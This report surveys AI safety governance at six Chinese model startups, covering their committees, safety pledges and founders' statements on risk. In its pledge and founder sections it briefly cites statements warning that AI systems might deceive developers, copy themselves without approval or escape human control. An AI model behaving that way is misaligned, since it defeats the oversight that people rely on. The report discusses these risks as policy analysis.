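# Who speaks for AI safety and policy at China's model startups: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI, StepFun and Baichuan

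## The six companies and who answers for safety in them

Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI, StepFun and Baichuan are Chinese startups, founded between 2019 and 2023, that build or have built large AI models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text, and often from images and sound, to converse, write software or work through problems. Commentators often group the six companies as China's AI "tigers". *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) uses the label to distinguish them from university labs and from established technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Several of the six publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, so the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

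Someone at each company has to decide which harms to test a model for, from leaking a customer's data to helping with a cyberattack, and when the model is fit for release. It is hard to learn from outside who makes these decisions. Zhipu and MiniMax publish annual disclosures because they are listed companies. Zhipu describes two committees with safety duties but doesn't name their members, and none of MiniMax's four senior managers has a safety or policy post. It is also unclear who is responsible at Moonshot, 01.AI, StepFun and Baichuan.

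### The companies and their leaders

Zhipu, also known as Zhipu AI and, outside China, as Z.ai, has the longest history. According to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), it grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It released its GLM training framework in 2021, the large open model GLM-130B in 2022 and the conversational model ChatGLM in 2023. The best outside evidence of its current standing is the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

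Zhipu became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million. In September 2026 it raised around $5 billion more, including about $2 billion from a share placement, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

Three people lead Zhipu. Caixin's July profile *智谱三杰* (2026) lists Tang Jie as chief scientist, Zhang Peng as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. That month Tang wrote to staff about a new plan for research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), and TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) calls Tang the founder. Yet Tang does not sit on the board, which formally oversees the company. Zhipu's stock exchange filing on a shareholders'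 meeting of 13 November, *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026), lists nine directors, including Liu and Zhang but not Tang.

MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong exchange one day after Zhipu. It was founded in December 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *MiniMax* profile. Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the computer vision company SenseTime, holds most of the power. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Yun Yeyi, also from SenseTime, is president.

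MiniMax makes the M2 series of language models, the video generator Hailuo, and Talkie and Xingye, two apps for chatting with AI characters. Consumer products such as these brought in about two thirds of its 2025 revenue of $79 million, and 73% of all revenue came from outside mainland China. Revenue for the first half of 2026 alone was $116.6 million, according to Quartr's *MiniMax Group* (2026). China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported in June that the company was also preparing a second listing, on the mainland.

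Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, is best known for its Kimi chatbot and models. The Kimi K2 series of 2025 specialised in coding and in operating other software, known as tool use. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a ranking from 4 December 2025, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, in which Kimi-K2-Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 tied for first place among open-weight models. They warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but the ranking gives a rough idea of how the six companies compared at the time. No model from MiniMax, StepFun, 01.AI or Baichuan was among the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models.

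The remaining three were also founded in 2023, each by a well-known figure in Chinese technology. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business, founded 01.AI, which made the Yi models. Jiang Daxin left Microsoft to found StepFun, which makes the Step models. Wang Xiaochuan, who built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan.

As of December 2026, it is doubtful whether 01.AI or Baichuan still trains frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability available. In 2025, 01.AI moved away from training the largest models and toward business software, while Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Meinhardt and colleagues still counted both among the Chinese developers pursuing open models at the end of that year. Their status matters for safety because a company that builds applications on other firms' models has less reason to employ people who test for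 the most severe risks.

### What "safety" means in a Chinese company

Committee names and job titles in China are easy to misread, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, "security" usually refers to protecting a system and its data from intruders, and "safety" to keeping the system from causing harm. A "head of *anquan*" could be responsible for either or both.

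In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The official English version translates the word as "safety", whereas official translations of some earlier documents used "security", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance.

A dispute in September 2026 involved *anquan* in the narrower sense. After users raised concerns about how Zhipu's ZCode software handled their data, Zhipu promised to open the code to inspection and invited the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, to carry out an *anquan* audit. The audit mainly concerned what data the software retains, according to Caijing's *智谱回应数据隐私争议* (2026). Calling it a "safety audit" in an English headline would have been a defensible translation,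 but it would have misled readers.

Under rules from July 2023, a company must register a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. Concordia AI says that at the end of 2024 the process resembled a licensing regime. The company must carry out a safety and security assessment, which tests the model on a bank of questions. The cyberspace authorities get access to the model before release so they can check its performance themselves. Both the provincial and national authorities must then approve. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

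The test questions follow a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and deal mainly with domestic concerns: content that violates "core socialist values" (the state's official list of civic virtues), discriminatory content and commercial violations. The document also mentions long-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI systems, but these are not the main focus of testing in the filing process.

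So a Chinese AI company needs *anquan* staff to build the question banks, filter the answers and deal with the regulator, whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This is safety work of a kind, since a filter that blocks incitement to violence protects people. But it is also regulatory compliance, and a large *anquan* team is weak evidence that a company tests whether its models could help someone make bioweapons.

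### Named posts and teams

Zhipu describes the most elaborate structure. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* gives a Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee overall responsibility for ethical review, writing the rules and overseeing model development from start to finish. The committee must review a model before development begins and again before the service launches. At the launch stage, it must also draft user agreements, set up complaint channels, monitor public opinion around the clock and prepare a three-tier emergency plan.

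This committee reviews models before launch, so in principle it has the power that matters most, which is to stop a release. Zhipu gives no example of it doing so, and the description of the committee contains no names.

The controls around the committee's work look much like preparation for the filing process. Zhipu keeps a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data. The people who label that data follow rules "in alignment with the core socialist values". A "Blue Team" attacks the system to find weaknesses, and the company uses the results to update its term library and security policies. Zhipu describes the team's work only in connection with controlling content, though such a team could also look for dangerous capabilities.

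A second body, the Security, Compliance and Technical Assurance Committee, handles information, and its work concerns *anquan* in the sense of security. Its organisation chart shows a chair and a deputy chair, again unnamed, and three sub-committees on data security, information security and the protection of personal information. In 2025 Zhipu trained the committee's contacts in each business line on these subjects. A session in February covered privacy checks for mobile apps, and one in August covered reporting data security problems and transmitting data safely. In November the company ran drills for a data breach, tampering with core data, a database intrusion and a phishing attack.

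The board sits above both committees. It has ultimate responsibility for environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and has set up a committee on ESG and strategy. Zhipu identified "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" as one of 22 topics material to its business. Responsibility for safety is therefore clearly placed within the company, but an outsider with a question about GLM-5.2 would still not know whom to contact.

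MiniMax discloses less about who is responsible for safety. The senior management section of its annual report lists Yan, Yun, Zhao Pengyu, who leads language model research, and Zhou Yucong, who leads visual model research. None of the four biographies lists safety, security or public policy as a duty. The board has committees for audit, remuneration, nominations and corporate governance, but none specifically for safety. As at Zhipu, the whole board is responsible for ESG matters, which at MiniMax include information security, privacy and product responsibility.

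MiniMax may still have someone in charge of safety. It had 415 employees at the end of 2025, so a safety lead could easily rank too low to get a biography in an annual report. The company also has commercial reasons to want one, given its companion apps and many users abroad. Both MiniMax and Zhipu have signed an industry pledge that includes a promise to appoint a responsible leader, so each may have one whose name isn't public.

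*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), which the World Internet Conference published in December 2025, lists Peng Tao and Shen Juncheng of MiniMax among its experts and contributors. MiniMax is the only one of the six startups on the list. The list gives no job titles, and their posts remain unclear. It also mixes members of the conference's AI safety programme with people who only supplied content or comments. Peng and Shen are the best available lead to whoever handles safety policy at MiniMax, but the list alone does not show that either is its safety officer.

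Job advertisements might help where names are missing, because a company that is building a safety team has to recruit for it. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected the openings at Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026 and used them to infer each company's strategy. The sample did not include StepFun, 01.AI or Baichuan.

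The study reports nothing about safety jobs. It compares the six employers across eight product areas, including coding, companion characters, robotics and voice, but not safety. The published results don't show whether there were few safety postings or the researchers did not look for them. Anyone could check by searching the same careers pages for *anquan*, alignment and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own model), but they would have to read each advertisement in full because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

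The postings do show whom the companies sell to, which probably affects which kind of safety work comes first. Wu and colleagues found that most of Zhipu's sales and marketing openings involved selling to other organisations, and some named government institutions and state-owned enterprises as target clients. Nearly three quarters of Zhipu's 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. Customers like these will ask about data security first, which is consistent with the committees Zhipu chose to describe.

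At Moonshot and MiniMax, the same kinds of openings were mostly for marketing. Moonshot was also hiring people to work on coding agents and to buy data centre capacity, so it was still expanding in mid-2026. None of this identifies anyone at Moonshot who is responsible for safety.

In the table, "None named" applies only to the document in the last column. "Unknown" marks an open question, so the company may still have such a person.

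| Company | Founder or chief executive | Named safety or policy officer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist; Zhang Peng, chief executive | None named; an ethics review committee and a security and compliance committee, both without published members | Caixin; *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | None named among senior managers; Peng Tao and Shen Juncheng contributed to a governance report, posts unknown | MiniMax; Zeng and colleagues |
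| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, founder | Unknown | Job postings in Wu and colleagues, which do not cover the point |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, founder | Unknown | None |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, founder | Unknown | None |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, founder | Unknown | None |

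## The safety pledges the companies signed

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have each signed two voluntary safety pledges. The UK and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which works closely with CAICT, launched the second, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, that December. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan are not among the known signatories of either.

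Each pledge requires a company to make someone responsible for safety, but that person's duties would differ considerably from one pledge to another. The Seoul commitments require a company to set a risk limit in advance and hold back any model that exceeds it, but the AIIA commitments do not.

### What the Seoul commitments require

The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four set out a procedure.

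A company starts by assessing its model's risks. It must do this before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Outside evaluators and the company's home government may contribute test results.

The company then sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. A threshold can refer to a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the model's setting, but it should be clear whether a model has passed it. "We do not release dangerous models" would be too vague. "We do not release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen more than a search engine would" comes closer, provided the company also describes how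 it measures the help.

The third paragraph covers safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Under the fourth, a company whose model reaches a threshold anyway may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

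Timing matters most for open-weight models. Zhipu cannot recall GLM-5.2, so an assessment that comes after release is too late.

In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign roles and resources for them, be open about how they carry them out, and explain what part outsiders play. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

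The pledge lets each company judge for itself whether a model is below the threshold, and there is no penalty for getting it wrong. It also covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". CAISI put GLM-5.2 roughly level with an American model from six months earlier, so on a strict reading even Zhipu's best work might fall outside the pledge, though there is no sign that Zhipu has argued this.

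### Who signed at Seoul and afterwards

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the need for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". His statement does not mention thresholds or a safety framework.

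Several American signatories were represented by policy or governance executives. Google DeepMind's statement came from its general counsel and head of governance, OpenAI's from its vice president of global affairs, and Anthropic's from its head of global affairs. Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, is the only person publicly attached to its signature. This does not prove that Zhipu lacked a policy team, since Cohere, a Canadian company, also used its chief executive.

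*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people behind the commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit because they considered China's participation critical. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, therefore warns against reading the companies' absence as a lack of interest. But Singer does not name the companies or report their answers, and it remains unknown whether Moonshot or any of the others turned down an offer.

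In an article published on 28 January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign in time for the Paris summit, and two did. The UK government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, according to its page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which shows no later update. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese startups MiniMax and 01.AI, the American startup Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

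The Paris summit opened three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to write a safety framework unless they had already started. MLex did not name anyone who had signed for MiniMax or 01.AI, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions.

Observers disagree about whether Zhipu kept its promise. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), in the magazine AI Frontiers, concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited Zhipu with a published framework that the company was still putting into practice.

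### The AIIA commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AIIA commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They included three of the six startups, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The list uses registered company names, so MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu Technology, 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything Technology, and Zhipu as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology.

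In the first of the six commitments, each company promises to designate a leader for AI "safety and security" and to set up specialised teams that assess risks, according to the English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Because the Chinese text uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, a head of data security could fill that post without testing a model for dangerous abilities. The company also doesn't have to publish the leader's name.

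The second commitment is to have specialists attack each model before it is released or updated. The third and fourth concern the security of data and of the hardware and software that run the models. The fifth is to tell the public what a model can do, as well as its limits and risks. The sixth is to study risks in new areas such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI, which includes robots.

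The AIIA has no binding way to enforce the pledge either, but the pledge has state backing. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA. Singer recounts that AIIA working groups drafted recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might reasonably treat the 2024 commitments as a preview of later rules and start hiring people to prepare for them.

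### Thresholds and stopping

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the promises are very similar and sometimes identically worded. The two differ most on what a company must do about a model that turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment |
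| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no further definition |
| When a model exceeds the limit | Set procedures; in the extreme, no development or deployment | A process for reducing risks; no promise to stop |
| Testing | Internal and external attacks on the model, aimed at severe and new threats | Attacks by specialists before release; reliability tests in fields such as healthcare and finance |
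| People | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased weights against intruders and insiders | Detection of tampered training data, encryption, access controls, penetration tests and incident response |
| Open-weight release | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
| Openness | A published safety framework and reports on its implementation | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and risks |

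The "baselines" in the AIIA text are its closest equivalent to the Seoul thresholds. A baseline could serve the same purpose if a company defined it precisely and refused to release any model that failed to meet it. But the text doesn't require signatories to publish or explain their baselines, and it doesn't specify what happens when a model falls short.

If testers found a week before launch that a new model could break into hospital computer systems without human help, a company following the Seoul commitments would compare this ability with its threshold, add safeguards and test again. If the risk were still too high, it would have to cancel the launch. A company following only the AIIA commitments must also test its models by attacking them before release, so it should have found the problem too, and it would need some process for reducing the danger. But it could launch with a partial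 fix and still claim to have met its commitments.

Singer suggests, plausibly, that the government may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. CAICT was familiar with the stricter approach. According to Concordia AI, it referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it asked signatories how they were implementing the pledge. Both documents set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

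The Chinese pledge has stricter requirements on data and infrastructure, and it includes a short clause on open-source releases, on which several of the six have built their reputations abroad. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges, so the looser Chinese wording doesn't release them from the promise to stop that they made under the Seoul commitments.

### The disclosures of July 2025 and the revised text

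CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. Full answers would have revealed much about who was responsible for safety at Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The public got only brief summaries of 43 common practices, on a website that CAICT and the AIIA opened in July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found these summaries fairly generic and of little help in understanding what any individual company did. The disclosures are some evidence that CAICT followed up on the pledge, but very weak evidence about the three startups.

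The website also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. They brought the total to 22 as of July 2025. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan were still not on the list, though they may have joined since.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutions released a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Concordia AI's comparison shows that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth gained a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but lost its references to agents and embodied AI. A new seventh commitment covered international cooperation. The revision did not add a promise to stop development.

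AI Frontiers described this text as a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent. A reader objected that it was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies naturally had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were implementing the original pledge.

The technology site IT Home reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) that representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute jointly released the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. CAICT would then work with the signatory companies to put it into practice. DeepSeek's absence from such an event is little evidence of its attitude to safety. The framework consists of commitments written in much the same form as the original ones, so "work plan" is a poor description of it. It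 is unclear whether Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI consider themselves bound by the additions.

### Signatures by individuals

Two people from the six companies signed international statements in 2025 under their own names. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus, which came out of a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists on 22–25 July. According to Concordia AI, the Shanghai Consensus warned that AI systems might deceive people and escape their control, and called for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour. Zhu's signature is the clearest link between StepFun and international work on severe AI risks, but it did not commit the company to anything.

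*Individual Signatories*, published by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, lists Zhipu's Tang Jie among the initial signatories. The call urges governments to agree on limits that AI must not cross, and it began during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. Zhipu had already promised at Seoul to set its own thresholds, so Tang's personal appeal is consistent with the company's pledge.

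### Pledges in 2026

Four pledges from the second half of 2026 came from governments or industry bodies. None of the six startups is known to have signed any of them, though only partial lists of signatories are available for two of the pledges.

In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data, with 31 companies as its first signatories. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine. *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina, adds the delivery company Meituan and the internet company Lianshang. The other 25 signatories are unidentified, and any of the six startups could be among them. The pact concerns privacy, so signing it would reveal little about how a company handles frontier risk, the severe harm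 that the most capable models could cause.

The White House pledge of 29 September covers frontier risk directly, including a model's abilities in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical threats. It also requires an independent board committee to oversee how problems are corrected. All the signatories named in China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) lead American companies.

On 4 November, CAICT and a group of companies published a pact on the development of AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), from the news site Ifeng, lists 18 of the 20 founding members, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Xiaomi but none of the six startups. *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026), from Eastmoney, also mentions Volcengine, which may be a separate member from ByteDance's Douyin. At most two of the six startups can therefore have been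 founders, though other companies may join later.

The Wuzhen pact comes closer to a stopping rule than the AIIA commitments do. Its members promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and cut off abnormal behaviour, according to Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The pact lists agents exceeding their authority or escaping control among the dangers. But cutting off an agent's abnormal behaviour is a much smaller step than cancelling a model before release.

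The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The French presidency's text (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) cites the Seoul commitments among the earlier work it builds on. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the need to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The signatories did not agree on shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

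Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc counts ten, adding Sakana AI. Neither list includes a Chinese company, and China did not sign. Companies that release open-weight models could evidently join, since Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both did. It is unclear whether the organisers invited any of the six startups.

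In the table, "not listed" means the company is not among the known signatories. "None found" means no signature was found, but the lists from July and November 2026 are incomplete. The Seoul dates are when the UK government announced or added each company.

| Company | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | Pledges in 2026 | Person who signed or spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 21 May 2024 | 24 December 2024 | None found | Zhang Peng spoke for the company at Seoul; Tang Jie signed the red lines call personally in 2025 |
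| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | 24 December 2024 | None found | No one named |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | 24 December 2024 | None found | No one named |
| Moonshot | Not listed | Not listed | None found | No one named |
| StepFun | Not listed | Not listed | None found | Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus personally in July 2025 |
| Baichuan | Not listed | Not listed | None found | No one named |

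## What the founders have said about AI risk

Tang Jie of Zhipu has made the most detailed known statement on frontier risk by any leader of the six companies. In a letter to staff in July 2026, he argued that research on controlling superintelligence must advance together with research on building it. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had joined an international meeting on catastrophic AI risks two years earlier. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI has written at length about lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Much less is known about the views of Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Jiang Daxin of StepFun and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan.

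None of these companies has publicly named a safety officer, so its founder or chief executive is the closest it has to a public voice on AI risk. But a founder's speech or letter takes little effort and does not commit the company to anything.

### Tang Jie

Tang's letter, "The great wave has arrived" (巨浪已来), is dated 11 July 2026. *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reprints the full text from the technology outlet 36Kr. Tang addressed the letter to Zhipu's staff and to "partners" interested in the future of AI, so he probably meant it to be read outside the company.

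Investors were a likely audience too. TMTPost's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026) points out that some early shareholders had just become free to sell their shares, soon after Zhipu's market value briefly passed HK$1.27 trillion. This timing is a reason to be careful with the letter's larger promises.

Tang announced a two-year plan called Touch High, which puts research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. Its four priorities are tasks that last weeks or longer, agents that work without supervision, models that train themselves, and *anquan* governance. TechNode translates the fourth as "extreme safety governance", while The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* uses "ultimate security governance". "Safety" fits better because Tang is mainly writing about what the models themselves might do.

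Tang calls this the priority that most needs emphasis, and argues that the more capable AI becomes, the more robust the constraints on it must be. The letter describes three kinds of work:

- **Values.** Zhipu would build human ethics, social norms and national law into what a model aims for, instead of adding safety patches afterwards.
- **Interpretability.** Zhipu would invest on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions by studying its internal workings.
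- **Governance.** Zhipu would take part in international AI governance and guard against misuse.

The first of these mixes frontier risk with the content rules that Chinese regulators already enforce. Tang doesn't explain how to make ethics an "axiom" of a model, and no developer has a reliable way to do it.

Interpretability is much more clearly about frontier risk. If researchers could read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, they might catch it deceiving them even when its answers looked harmless. Ten billion yuan is roughly $1.4 billion, or about 13 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, and the letter gives no timetable or budget for spending it. According to *Anthropic呼吁放缓AI能力提升，奥尔特曼与马斯克罕见响应* (罗, 2026), about 60% of the net proceeds from Zhipu's September fundraising will go to the next GLM models, self-training and computing power, and another 15% to business expansion, investments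 and possible acquisitions. Interpretability is not among the uses 罗 lists, though it may get part of the remaining 25% or of the research money.

Tang also writes that work on superintelligence must proceed together with work on "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularised in 2023 for the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. As a reason for urgency, Tang mentions a leading foreign model whose developer delayed its full release because of the risks. The model is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

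The plan for self-training is in tension with this. Tang wants to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, closed off from the outside world, so that its progress no longer depends on how fast human engineers work. Elsewhere in the letter, Tang calls speed the most important thing in the era of large models. A sandbox limits what a system can do during training, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is safe to release. For that, Zhipu would need tests and a point at which it would stop. Tang mentions neither, though Zhipu had already promised at Seoul to set a stopping point.

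In the letter, Tang argues that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, and offers GLM-5.2 as proof of Zhipu's commitment. A good argument for this view is that outside researchers can study the internal workings of an open-weight model directly, whereas with a closed model they usually depend on the access its developer allows. But anyone can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and Zhipu can't recall the model once its weights are released.

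It is unclear how Tang would weigh these points for a much more dangerous model. In the letter, he promises to make the most advanced abilities "as open as possible", which leaves room for exceptions, but he doesn't name any. He may soon face the question in practice. In June 2026 he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A 19 June Wallstreetcn headline describes the exchange slightly differently: a user asked when Chinese models would reach the level of Fable, another Anthropic model, Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

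Most of the ChinaTalk article consists of invented scenarios about a future model called GLM 6. In one, Tang's team has "deeply internalized the risks of misuse" and Zhipu delays the launch. In another, the internet regulator summons Tang to negotiate over the model. The article labels these scenes as fiction, and they are not evidence of anything Tang has said or done.

An undated set of Tang's slides, Tsinghua KEG's *Super intelligence*, is less informative. One diagram includes a component that detects errors and feeds them back to the model. This would make answers more reliable, but reliability is a different problem from control, because a model could make very few mistakes and still pursue a goal its developers never intended.

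### Zhang Peng

Zhang Peng took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that also included people from government and industry. The meeting's joint statement proposed red lines against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval and help, seeking power, assisting in making weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their developers.

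This was two months before Zhang spoke for Zhipu at Seoul. The Beijing statement is much more specific than Zhang's Seoul remark about human values and ethical standards, but it was a collective text, and Zhang's contribution to the discussion is unknown.

The first red line is directly relevant to the Touch High plan. Tang's self-training system would not necessarily cross it, since people at Zhipu could approve each round of changes. But the less human engineers limit the system's progress, the less that approval would mean. Neither leader is known to have said publicly who at Zhipu gives the approval or what they check beforehand.

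### Kai-Fu Lee

Lee's best-known views on AI risk predate 01.AI. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he was most concerned about jobs, and estimated that within 10 to 20 years AI would be technically capable of automating 40–50% of those in the United States. His main proposed remedy was a "social investment stipend", which would pay people for caring for others, community service and education. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2019, he predicted that AI would displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years.

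Lee turned to deliberate harm in *AI 2041* (2021), a book of short stories and essays written with the novelist Chen Qiufan. In an essay on autonomous weapons, Lee argued mainly that small drones that find and kill a person without a human operator could become cheap enough for terrorists. He added that it might be hard to trace an attack to whoever ordered it. He discussed keeping a human in control of each decision to kill, as well as bans and regulation, and recognised that military powers would resist a ban.

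This is a frontier risk in that the harm could be severe, but the danger comes from the people who use the weapon. Lee was much less worried about AI escaping human control. Both books treated human-level general intelligence as distant and dependent on further scientific breakthroughs, and so gave little weight to the risk of a superintelligence causing human extinction.

That judgement depended on a forecast that has held up poorly. Lee made the forecast before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and before founding a company to build large models. It would be unfair to present it as Lee's current view, and it's unclear whether Lee has publicly revised it.

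Lee's later comments on open models have mostly been about business. In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he told Bloomberg that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year while facing a competitor that gave its model away. That argument explains why a startup might choose open weights or build on someone else's, but it doesn't address what happens if a model anyone can download is dangerous.

### Yan Junjie, Yang Zhilin, Jiang Daxin and Wang Xiaochuan

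Yan Junjie wrote to MiniMax's staff on 10 July 2026, the day before Tang's letter. Yan promised to take no pay until the company achieves artificial general intelligence, to give long-serving contributors personal shares worth 4% of the company over four years, and to put another 1% toward open-source communities. National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) compares the two letters and finds that Tang wrote more about technology and research, while Yan focused on the founder's and team's long-term commitment. Yan's promises are about incentives and, if anything, tie the founder's own reward more closely to reaching general intelligence.

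In a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yan argued that no single organisation would monopolise AI, partly because developers align their models with different goals. One model might be a dependable programmer and another good at dealing with people. Yan used "alignment" mostly to mean giving a product its character, whereas safety researchers use it to mean making a model do what people intend, including when it is powerful enough to resist them. Yan said little in the speech about frontier risk.

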